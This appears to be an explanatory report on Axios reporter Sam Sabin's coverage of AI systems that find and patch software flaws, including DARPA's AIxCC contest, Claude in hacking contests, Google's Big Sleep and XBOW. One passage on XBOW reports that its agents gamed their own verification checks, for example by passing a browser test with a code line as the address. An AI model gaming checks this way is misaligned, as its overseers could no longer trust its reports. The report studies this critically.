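# Sam Sabin's reporting on AI that finds and fixes software flaws

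## Sam Sabin's beat and how the reporting is made

Sam Sabin is a cybersecurity reporter at Axios, an American news outlet, and writes its weekly newsletter, Axios Future of Cybersecurity. Since 2024, Sabin has regularly covered artificial intelligence that finds and repairs software flaws, including government contests for such systems, the products security companies build on them, and the debate over whether they help attackers or defenders more. The reporting follows events week by week and draws much of its material from conversations with the companies and officials it covers, so its value depends a good deal on how well their claims held up.

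Sabin had already written newsletters for Politico, Morning Consult and DC Inno before greeting readers of *Codebook*, Axios' twice-weekly cybersecurity newsletter (Sabin, 2022). In the February 25, 2025 issue, Axios announced that *Codebook* would take a new name and come out once a week (Axios, 2025). The first issue under the new name, *Future of Cybersecurity*, followed on March 4. In it, Sabin (2025) described the intended readers as executives learning to fend off hackers, federal officials trying to help them, and anyone curious about what hackers are up to. By then, Sabin had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area after close to a decade of covering policy in Washington.

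An issue usually runs 1,400 to 2,100 words. It has one long item, a few shorter ones, a page of links to other outlets' stories and a closing joke or personal note. When there is big news, Axios sends an extra edition that it calls a Thought Bubble. The first issue also promised a weekly security tip and a weekly "threat spotlight" on a new hacking tactic, but by August 2025 an issue could have neither.

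Axios' page on its reporter, *Sam Sabin*, gives Sabin's job title and newsletter. Sabin was still reporting for Axios in December 2026. On December 3, *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) covered a warning in which eight technology companies and the National Security Agency urged organizations to replace their encryption at once because of new discoveries made with AI.

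### From a flaw to a fix

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is the code or method that uses the flaw, and a *patch* is the change to the software that removes it.

Suppose a volunteer maintains ThumbPress, a small free program that shrinks photographs. Five thousand websites use it, including a clinic's, where patients upload pictures of their insurance cards. A researcher tests ThumbPress by *fuzzing*, which means feeding it large numbers of malformed files and watching for crashes. One file crashes it, and after two days the researcher works out why. The file gives a false width, and ThumbPress uses that width without checking it, so it writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. An attacker could use this flaw to run commands on the clinic's server by uploading a carefully made file. The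 flaw is still a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

The researcher writes to the volunteer privately. (A large company might run a *bug bounty*, a program that invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for money.) The volunteer reproduces the crash, adds two lines that check the width, and publishes a new version the same afternoon.

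The clinic's server still runs the old version. The clinic's IT contractor comes once a month and wants to test the new version against the booking system first. Installing it also requires restarting the server, which means losing an evening of bookings. Some of the other site owners bought a photo-gallery product that contains ThumbPress and don't know they need to do anything. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the two versions, see the added lines and work backwards to the flaw. Finding the vulnerability and fixing the code took one person each, but removing it everywhere takes five thousand separate decisions by people with other things to do. A tool that speeds up only the finding gives them more updates to deal with.

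The clinic's difficulties are common. The June 2 issue of Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the same two reasons for slow patching: some systems need a full reboot, and some need several rounds of tests before a security team will risk the change. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), drawing on Verizon's annual report on data breaches, says companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that one attacker built a working exploit within nine hours of a flaw's disclosure. This is a single case from a vendor, but even an attacker who took a hundred times as long would have had a working exploit before the median company had patched.

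A much larger case in October 2026 involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that a patch was already available when officials in countries including the United States and Japan told companies to apply it or consider taking their sites down. Some site owners, including those of Wikipedia and 4chan, took services offline until they had time to install the patch.

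The AI in these stories is usually a *large language model* (LLM), a model trained on text and code that can read and write both. An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a debugger or a command line. In the invented case, an agent could do the researcher's work and could probably write the volunteer's two lines. The contractor's work is harder to hand over because much of it is getting permission and scheduling an outage. Sabin (2026) made the general point in *Future of Cybersecurity* in April, writing that finding and exploiting flaws is "a whole lot easier than patching them."

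### The labelled form

Axios writers build stories from points of one or two sentences, many of which open with a bold label. "Why it matters" introduces the stakes and usually comes straight after the opening sentence. "Driving the news" introduces the event, "Yes, but" and "Reality check" introduce an objection or a limit, and "What to watch" closes many stories.

The form works well in an August 5, 2025, item in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) about Project Ire, a prototype Microsoft agent that takes a suspicious file apart and decides, without a human analyst, whether it is malicious. Under "Why it matters," the item calls the tool "a breakthrough for cyber defenders." It later reports that Microsoft ran the agent on nearly 4,000 files that its Defender security software had flagged, and that almost nine in ten of the files the agent called malicious really were. Under the next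 label, "Yes, but," the item adds that the agent caught only about a quarter of all the malicious files in the test.

The agent's *precision*, the share of flagged files that are actually malicious, was nine in ten. Its *recall*, the share of malicious files that get flagged, was a quarter. If 1,000 of the 4,000 files were malicious, the agent would catch about 250, miss about 750, and raise fewer than 30 false alarms. An analyst could act on its alarms but would have to check every file it passed. The item quotes Microsoft describing the overall performance as "moderate," which is some way from a breakthrough, but a reader who stopped at "Why it matters" would not have learned that.

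Microsoft published that limit itself, but sometimes Sabin supplies one. The April 2026 issue reported OpenAI's test results for GPT-5.5, which had completed 96.3% of a set of capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which the player breaks into a system prepared for the purpose. Under "Reality check," Sabin pointed out that real networks are messier, so the score probably overstated the model's ability. Sabin added a similar caveat to a more alarming story, the lead item of July 28, 2026, in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and under "Yes, but" Sabin noted that researchers had switched off the models' safety guardrails for a test.

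The newsletter's "Reality check" label doesn't always introduce the limitation that matters. The first issue covered the research lab Mitre's tests of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The item's opening sentence reports that R1 got a "nearly perfect score" on questions about offensive hacking. The next point calls this a "perfect score," and the one after it reports that R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. The "Reality check" then covers how slowly the model worked but doesn't discuss the score.

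The PHP story has no "Yes, but." Its headline credits AI with uncovering the flaw. According to the text, researchers found the two bugs "partly with an OpenAI model," and OpenAI described its model's role in finding one of them.

Short points also leave little room for technical explanation. In the December 2026 story on encryption, Sabin and Olson describe RSA, a widely used encryption method, as resting on "factoring massive prime numbers." Primes have no smaller factors, and RSA relies instead on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. The error doesn't affect the story's news, but readers who want to know how an attack works are better off reading the document the story is based on.

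### Interviews, conferences and exclusives

The three main items in the April 28, 2026 issue drew on different kinds of sources. For the lead, Sabin interviewed Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, at a security summit in Arlington, Virginia. The second drew on panels at a Vanderbilt University conference in Nashville, where Sabin also heard one of the speakers take reporters' questions. For the third, Sabin worked through OpenAI's system card, the document in which the company reports its tests of a new model.

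Conferences are important to this beat. The previous week's issue of Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) included a note that Sabin was on a plane to both events and would like to meet readers for coffee. The issue also reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead US agency for civilian cyber defense, was not among the more than 40 organizations with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities. No company had offered that news. A week later Sabin asked CISA employees to get in touch over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. By June the newsletter was reporting on the agency's shrinking role, citing unnamed sources in industry and close to the administration. Readers cannot check such sources, but these sources were not launching a product.

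Most of the people Sabin quotes by name are executives or former government officials. In May 2025, Sabin (2025) interviewed Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, in *Future of Cybersecurity*. Mandia expected an attack using AI agents within a year. An extra edition in February 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026), was based on several weeks of talks with security experts and former senior officials. These sources are worth calling because they see attacks that outsiders never hear about, but many of them also earn more when readers are worried.

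In the longer survey of October 2025, published in *AM Deep Dive*, Sabin (2025) quoted or cited five people by name on AI-powered attacks and the defenses against them. One worked for Google and two for Palo Alto Networks, both of which sell security products, and one was a partner in a venture capital firm. The fifth was Jen Easterly, whom the piece identifies as the former head of CISA. She had also joined the advisory board of the security company Huntress that August, as Sabin's newsletter reported at the time. These ties don't make the five wrong, and Sabin can be frank about motive. When the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks predicted that attackers would outpace defenders in using AI, the extra edition of December 5, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), called the prediction "partly a sales pitch" before explaining why it was still worth hearing.

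Companies also give Axios material before they publish it. Okta, which sells login security, shared early research on phishing pages that hackers had built with an AI tool in as little as 30 seconds, and Axios labeled the resulting item in *Future of Cybersecurity* "Exclusive." The consulting firm Accenture did the same with a report on hiring in June 2026. In October, the internet-scanning company Censys shared data on AI software exposed to the public internet. It counted nearly 114,000 systems running n8n, a widely used product, and about 77,000 of those ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical vulnerability. Sabin (2026) added in *Forget the sandbox*, under "Yes, but," that the count did not establish whether anyone could exploit those systems.

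The lead item of August 5, 2025 came about the same way. Anthropic gave Axios an exclusive preview of an experiment in which its staff had entered its model Claude in student hacking competitions, several days before the company presented the work at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The item included details that a press release would probably have left out, such as that Claude lost its way when one challenge opened with an animation of fish swimming across the screen.

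The item includes little outside comment. Both people it quotes by name worked on Anthropic's red team, the group that attacks the company's models to find their weaknesses. The organizers of one contest supply a single line, on why the AI teams had failed its last challenge. Anthropic chose the experiment and the week of publication, and the item closes with the head of the red team urging defenders to use AI models, which Anthropic sells. The other main items in that issue were Easterly's appointment at Huntress, a young company's funding round, and the Microsoft prototype, so all four began with a company that had something to announce. An exclusive of this kind is best read as the company's own account, probably relayed correctly, until someone outside the company has examined the work.

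### The main pieces, 2024 to 2026

The earliest item below, Axios' *Inside the U.S. competition to create AI security tools* (2024), covers the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government contest for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities on their own. Sabin (2025) reported on the final a year later in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. Sabin writes the newsletter and its extra editions. This report cites the standalone stories from August 2024 and July 2026 as Axios coverage.

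| Date | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 13, 2024 | Axios, story | AIxCC semifinal |
| March 4, 2025 | Sabin, newsletter | Mitre's hacking tests of DeepSeek's R1 |
| May 13, 2025 | Sabin, newsletter | Mandia's forecast of an attack using AI agents |
| August 5, 2025 | Axios, newsletter | Claude in hacking competitions; Project Ire |
| August 8, 2025 | Sabin, extra edition | AIxCC final |
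| October 25, 2025 | Sabin, long survey | AI-powered attacks and the defenses against them |
| December 5, 2025 | Axios, extra edition | Palo Alto Networks' chief on attackers' lead in AI |
| February 26, 2026 | Axios, extra edition | Preparing for a major AI-enabled attack |
| April 28, 2026 | Sabin, newsletter | Cyber Command's AI plans; GPT-5.5's test results |
| June 2, 2026 | Axios, newsletter | Cisco's move to disclosing fixed flaws twice a month |
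| July 21, 2026 | Axios, story | Shrinking time to patch |
| July 28, 2026 | Axios, newsletter | Hugging Face break-in; small models for defenders |
| October 13, 2026 | Sabin, newsletter | Keeping AI agents under control; exposed AI software |
| October 21, 2026 | Sabin, story | PHP flaws |
| December 3, 2026 | Sabin and Olson, story | Warning to replace current encryption |

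## AI in staged contests: AIxCC and hacking competitions

Contest organizers who plant flaws in software can measure what share of them an AI system misses, which is impossible with a real program because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it contains. Sabin's reporting in 2025 drew on one large contest of this kind, AIxCC, and on hacking competitions in which AI models compete against people.

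### How AIxCC worked

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran AIxCC with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Each team had to build a *cyber reasoning system*, which finds vulnerabilities, proves that they are real and patches them without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. They include members of three finalist teams, including the winners, and of the company that organized the contest. They therefore had the contest's full records, but also some stake in how it looks.

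For the final, the organizers took 24 open-source programs, such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, and added *synthetic vulnerabilities* to copies of most of them. They modeled many on known bugs but wrote them from scratch, so that no language model could have been trained on the answers. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others only a recent change to one, as when a developer reviews new code before accepting it.

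The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the teams could not intervene after deploying them, so a single fault could stop a system for good. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

A *proof of vulnerability*, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, earned one or two points, and a working patch earned three to six. A system could also earn up to one point by judging whether another tool's warning was genuine. Correctly bundling findings about the same flaw could earn up to seven points, but a wrong bundle could lose seven. The value of a submission fell over time, reaching half at the deadline. Systems also lost points for inaccuracy, so one that was right only 40% of the time on a task lost 13% of its points for that task.

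The organizers based these weights on how much of a developer's time each submission would save. In the ThumbPress example, the weights would cover the researcher's two days and the volunteer's two lines, but AIxCC has no counterpart to the clinic's contractor.

### One system, step by step

Buttercup, built by the New York security firm Trail of Bits, came second. Suppose the organizers had planted the unchecked width in a copy of ThumbPress.

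Buttercup starts hundreds of fuzzing processes. Each takes a sample image, changes some bytes, feeds the result to ThumbPress and records which parts of the code ran. If a changed file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. This is fast and requires no understanding of images, but that lack of understanding is also a weakness. If ThumbPress rejects any file with a wrong checksum, almost every random change produces a file that fails this first test.

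The language model helps with that obstacle by reading the source code and writing a short Python program that produces valid image files with correct checksums and odd widths. Buttercup adds those files to the fuzzer's pool. When the fuzzer stalls at some function, the model writes inputs meant to get past it.

Eventually one file makes ThumbPress write past the end of its memory. A *sanitizer*, a checking tool built into the test version of the program, stops the program and reports the line where this happened. Anyone can run the file again to confirm the flaw without relying on the model's claim. Buttercup sets aside crashes that look like repeats and submits the file as proof.

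The language model does most of the patching. One agent traces the crash back to the unchecked width, a second chooses how to fix it, a third writes the code, and a fourth studies failed attempts and advises the others. Buttercup then rebuilds ThumbPress, retries the crashing files and runs the program's own tests before submitting a patch.

Other finalists relied on language models much more. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which drew on interviews with rival teams, the team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain got about 90% of its proofs directly from the models and used fuzzing as a fallback.

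A patch can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had experts read the 53 patches that passed all automatic tests, of which 20 were wrong. In the image library libavif, one faulty AI-written patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures. The two top teams' systems did better in the contest, though 16% to 21% of their patches were incorrect.

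### The reported results and DARPA's correction

Axios reported in August 2024 that about 40 teams entered the semifinal and that their systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Axios also cautioned that the contest ran in a sandbox, so the vulnerable versions had never existed in the wild. This applies only to the planted flaws, because the code around them was real and could contain flaws of its own.

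A year later, Sabin reported that the seven finalists had found 77% of 70 planted flaws and patched 61%. They averaged 45 minutes per patch and $152 per task, and also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. These figures match the organizers' slides, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which give 54 flaws found and 43 patched.

DARPA then revised the total to 63 planted flaws after the contest's administrator reviewed the count, according to an editor's note to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The numbers of flaws found and patched stayed the same, so both percentages rose.

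| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as Sabin reported it | Final, as DARPA corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | about 60 (implied) | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The corrected announcement also contains an error. DARPA wrote that teams patched 68% of "the vulnerabilities identified," but they patched 43 of the 54 identified, which is 80%. The 68% figure is their share of all 63 vulnerabilities. Sabin could hardly have caught the wrong total of 70 on the day, since DARPA was still using it six weeks later in its podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025).

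All these percentages pool the seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any system found it. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, submitted 43 correct proofs, so a user who ran it alone would have found at most 43 of the 63 flaws.

In DARPA's slides, $152 is the average cost of one successful submission, which might be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle. The ACTION AI Institute, whose director advises the finalist Shellphish, instead described it as the average cost of identifying and patching a vulnerability. Total spending was $359,000, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, after excluding duplicates. DARPA's figure therefore probably includes many duplicates (one malfunctioning system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw). On the paper's numbers,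 the top three teams spent roughly $900 to $2,400 for each correct, non-duplicate proof, including patching. That is several times $152 but still modest beside bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Sabin's figure for the AI companies' contributions looks wrong. Sabin wrote that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had each given the teams over $1 million in credits. According to DARPA, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, plus $5,000 per team for the semifinal. DARPA lists Microsoft's cloud credits only for the semifinal and gives no amount. The three $350,000 contributions total $1.05 million, so Sabin may have mistaken the combined sum for each company's share.

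### How much of the result was AI

Sabin took the jump from 37% in the semifinal as a sign of how rapidly AI was advancing. Better models surely helped, but we can't tell how much from this comparison because much else changed between the rounds. Only the seven best teams remained, and they had another year to work, larger budgets and three unscored practice rounds. The organizers also planted different flaws and dropped a rule that had penalized systems for being better at patching flaws than at finding them.

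Conventional tools could also have found many of the flaws. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the final's programs under laboratory conditions, they found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. The contest systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of that gain. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that covered a recent change to the code, so the model had a short passage to read closely.

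Reliability strongly affected the ranking. Atlanta finished with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea. Both runners-up started well and then almost stopped scoring, probably after a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another finalist's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have placed in the top three. The scores are therefore better evidence of what these systems can do when they keep running than of whose AI was best.

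The systems also found real vulnerabilities, which can't be attributed to the artificial setting, but sources differ on how many. DARPA and Sabin gave 18, and Zhang and colleagues give 25. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27 candidates, all of which engineers later reproduced. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, the nonprofit that coordinated the reports to maintainers. Some of the 27 did not matter for security. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, don't treat an error caused by a document as a vulnerability, because they warn users to expect errors of any kind. An existing fuzzing service had already found one of the others. The systems were also uneven at repair. DARPA counted 11 patches for real flaws at the time, all in Java programs and none in C.

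### Claude against student hackers

Sabin reported on August 5, 2025 that Claude had finished in the top 3% of PicoCTF, the largest capture-the-flag contest for students. Keane Lucas, of Anthropic's red team, had started by pasting the first task into the ordinary Claude website. In another contest, which Sabin didn't name, Claude solved 11 of 20 tasks in ten minutes and five more in the next ten, reaching fourth place. At a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, five of the eight AI teams, including Claude's, solved 19 of 20 tasks, while 12% of human teams solved all 20.

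Anthropic's published results from seven contests support Sabin's numbers but make Claude look less impressive. Claude placed 297th of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF, which is indeed the top 3%, but nearly 4,000 of those teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one task, Claude was in the top 5%.

The contest Sabin didn't name was probably Hack The Box's, in which case the story presents one contest as two. Both had 20 tasks, and in both a researcher who was busy moving started Claude late. Sabin wrote that the delay was a few minutes and that Claude could otherwise have reached first place at one point. Anthropic says the delay was 32 minutes and calculates that, if Claude had started on time, it would have kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes and finished 22nd of 161 teams instead of 30th.

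Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) shows that the 12% refers to 19 of the 150 active human teams. The task that no AI team solved was also the one that the fewest human teams solved, so it may simply have been the hardest.

Sabin called these "basic hacking competitions," and Claude did worse in harder ones. Anthropic also entered it in PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, two of the most difficult events, and it solved nothing in either. Sabin's story doesn't mention these two events. At an invitation-only contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but it solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. In a college contest where teams defend a network against live attackers, it came sixth of nine.

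Anthropic entered the college contest again in 2026 with up to 32 agents, which finished seventh of 11 teams, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). At a capture-the-flag contest in November 2025, the best AI-aided teams worked three to four times faster than human-only teams. But the only team to finish all 36 tasks was human, while the best AI-aided team solved 32, according to Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). By April 2026, speed and spending on agents were deciding easier capture-the-flag contests, while AI working alone still failed most tasks at the hardest ones, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026).

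Those limits may not hold for newer models. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. Sabin's 2025 stories are now best read as a record of what Claude Sonnet 3.7 and other models of that time could do.

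A contest can show how quickly a system solves tasks that someone has prepared and knows to be solvable. It gives humans and machines the same tasks, and AIxCC also showed which flaws the systems missed. Real software is harder to work on. AIxCC's organizers supplied a small test program for each piece of code to be fuzzed and didn't score five projects that lacked one. Maintainers also didn't have to accept the patches for planted flaws, nor did users such as hospitals have to install them.

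### Who uses the AIxCC systems

After reporting the main results of the final, Sabin warned that companies "have to actually buy into" the new tools. All seven teams released their systems as open source, and Trail of Bits added a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. But most of the systems depended on the contest's cloud setup and were hard to run elsewhere. Team Atlanta's members at Georgia Tech built OSS-CRS, a common framework for running the systems on other machines. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts it.

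DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million in further prizes. Sabin wrote that teams would receive the money only as they showed that critical infrastructure organizations were using their tools. The condition turned out to be looser, since teams could earn the money without any such organization adopting their tools. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that teams were paid for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. By March they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000.

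The teams have continued to find vulnerabilities. By Woeste's count, the Fuzzing Brain team has reported 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects, and nine of the 25 have been fixed so far. These totals may overlap with the 83, but they are stronger evidence than the contest scores because outside maintainers examined the flaws and changed their code.

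Infrastructure operators have been slower to use these tools. In August 2024 Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, told Axios that the White House was already looking for ways to get the energy sector to use them. By spring 2026 Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations, its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators didn't understand how the system would work on their networks, some thought their own staff were enough, and some wanted it but couldn't get permission. DARPA has been more willing. In September it chose Xint.io, which bears the name of Theori's system, to look for flaws in messaging applications that the military uses, according to *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

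According to Cybersecurity Dive, the biggest success with infrastructure so far is a project in which Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services look for flaws in medical devices. The project has fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of hospitals and their suppliers. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for this project because Buttercup reads source code, and the software in these devices usually comes only in the binary form that machines run.

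## AI on real software and in security products

While DARPA ran its contest, companies had AI look for flaws in software that people already used. This software had no planted flaws to measure the results against, so a company's count of the flaws it found is only as trustworthy as the way they were checked. The checks range from a crash that anyone can reproduce to the opinion of the company's own staff.

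### Big Sleep

Google's Project Zero, whose researchers look for zero-days, and its AI lab DeepMind built Big Sleep, an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. Almost everything publicly known about Big Sleep comes from Google. Sabin did not mention it in the August 5, 2025 issue, which came out three weeks after Google announced the agent's best-known result.

Programmers repeat mistakes, and a fix in one place can leave the same flaw somewhere else. Attackers read published fixes to find these remaining flaws, which researchers call variants. Big Sleep tries to find them first. Google Project Zero (2024) described Big Sleep's first large trial, on SQLite, a free database engine that many other programs contain. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent each of the others with the developer's note on it. The agent then searched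 the current code for related problems that the developers had missed. The team thought this suited language models better than an open-ended search, because the agent starts with a specific theory about what might be wrong.

The trial revealed a flaw in how SQLite handles column numbers. Ordinary columns are numbered from zero, and −1 stands for the built-in row number. One function, which handles tables of generated number series, didn't account for −1. When a query specified a particular row number, the function subtracted one from −1 and used the result, −2, as a position in a short list. That position is before the start of the list, so the function overwrote part of a memory address that the program was about to use. Project Zero judged that an attacker could probably exploit this.

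The agent began with a vague idea that SQLite mishandled certain search conditions, and it adapted a test that came with the developer's change. The test failed because it needed an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent looked for something similar that the copy did have, chose the number-series table, and produced a crash from a slightly different bug than the one it was looking for. Its explanation became accurate only after the crash, but that hardly matters because a one-line query reproduces the crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

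Project Zero then fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. Its fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and the usual fuzzing setups for SQLite either left out the number-series extension or contained an older version of the function. The team wrote that a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep. The post describes a single successful run and gives no count of unsuccessful ones.

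Google made a much larger claim in July 2025. Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which was known only to attackers who were about to use it. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw.

People did an important part of this work. According to The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence staff had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw it was. They passed their clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that a person doing the agent's job would have had to pore over two versions of the source code. This suggests the clues had already narrowed the search to one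 program and perhaps to the differences between two releases.

Google wouldn't tell The Record who the attackers were or what traces they had left, and *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that it also refused to give SecurityWeek technical details. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the flaw existed and that SQLite fixed it in late June, but not that an attack was coming. SecurityWeek pointed out that CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities contained no SQLite flaws. That is weak evidence against Google, because the catalog is incomplete and wouldn't include an attack that Google stopped in time. The label "critical" looks too strong, because The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which is rated "high", and an attacker would first need a way to feed database commands to the program.

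Google lists the disclosed flaws that Big Sleep found on a public tracker, so they are easier to check than the story of the foiled attack. There were about 20 by August 2025, according to ai-era.pages.dev's timeline *Big Sleep (Google Project Zero + DeepMind)*, which cites TechCrunch.

### XBOW and the HackerOne ranking

XBOW sells an AI agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. In one sentence on August 5, 2025, Sabin reported that XBOW had become the first autonomous system to top the global leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. XBOW had led the US leaderboard in June. The global ranking is correct, but *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) specifies that it was for the second quarter of the year.

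Sabin also called XBOW "DARPA-backed," which is probably a mistake. XBOW named the investment firms Altimeter and Sequoia as its backers that June, and the longer list in Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026) also includes only private investors. A list of investors wouldn't show a research contract, so XBOW could still have had one with DARPA. But DARPA was about to hold the AIxCC final, in which XBOW had no part, and Sabin may have confused the two. In the same sentence, Sabin placed the company in Seattle, but GeekWire found that its headquarters there is a mailbox in a coworking space and that its founder, Oege de Moor, lives in Malta.

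HackerOne awards reputation points for the number and complexity of the flaws a hacker reports, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. A hacker can therefore reach the top of the rankings by reporting many modest flaws. HackerOne also scores impact from 1 to 50. XBOW scored around 17, presumably on that scale, reflecting mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, said such tools excel in volume but not yet in business impact.

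The company's own account, XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, says it submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gives the outcomes of 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, not yet resolved) | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Organizations had resolved or acknowledged 433 reports, about half of the 886 that had an outcome. The duplicates were presumably real flaws too, which would bring the share to nearly three quarters. XBOW says many of the "informative" reports described kinds of flaw that the rules excluded. Even with these allowances, the table contradicts the same post's claim that program owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue.

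### How XBOW checks its finds

A language model that reports flaws will report many that don't exist. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) explained why, using the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. If a million people take the test, 100 of them have the disease and the test catches 99. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is nearly 10,000 people. A positive result is therefore correct only about 1% of the time. Vulnerabilities are also rare, so a model that is usually right about individual pieces of code can still produce mostly false alarms.

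XBOW makes the agent supply evidence and checks it with ordinary code. On a machine the company controls, staff can hide a long random string in a file that no visitor should be able to read. If the agent returns the string, it has broken in.

XBOW couldn't hide anything on the servers of HackerOne's clients, so it needed other evidence there. For SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a website's database, the agent has to write two requests, one telling the database to wait one second and the other five. XBOW's code sends both and times the replies. For cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the agent supplies a web address, and an automated browser opens it to check whether the code runs.

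Agents found ways around these checks. One passed the browser test by giving a line of code as the address, which the browser would run even if the target site had no flaw. Random strings are harder to cheat, but finding one doesn't show whether the owner meant the file to be readable, as the owners of some home storage servers do. The strings also help little with flaws in a site's business rules, unless a person first decides what should be secret and plants a string there. XBOW says a language model does some of the checking. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate ran from zero to 10%, depending on the kind of flaw.

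Models have improved since then, but an independent project suggests that the problem persists. In July 2026, tl;dr sec described a bug-bounty bot that Joseph Thacker and a colleague had built on Claude Code. It found 126 vulnerabilities in five months. The pair cut false positives from 80% to 60% by adding a second bot that only tried to disprove the first one's findings.

### What people did, and the critics' case

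People chose the targets for XBOW's agent, sometimes gave it login details, and helped sort out which sites each bounty program allowed it to test, although XBOW advertises the agent as needing no human input. One program removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners. The security team reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers saw this as a sign that the system needed adjustment. Between these steps, the agent worked alone, doing what used to require a skilled tester.

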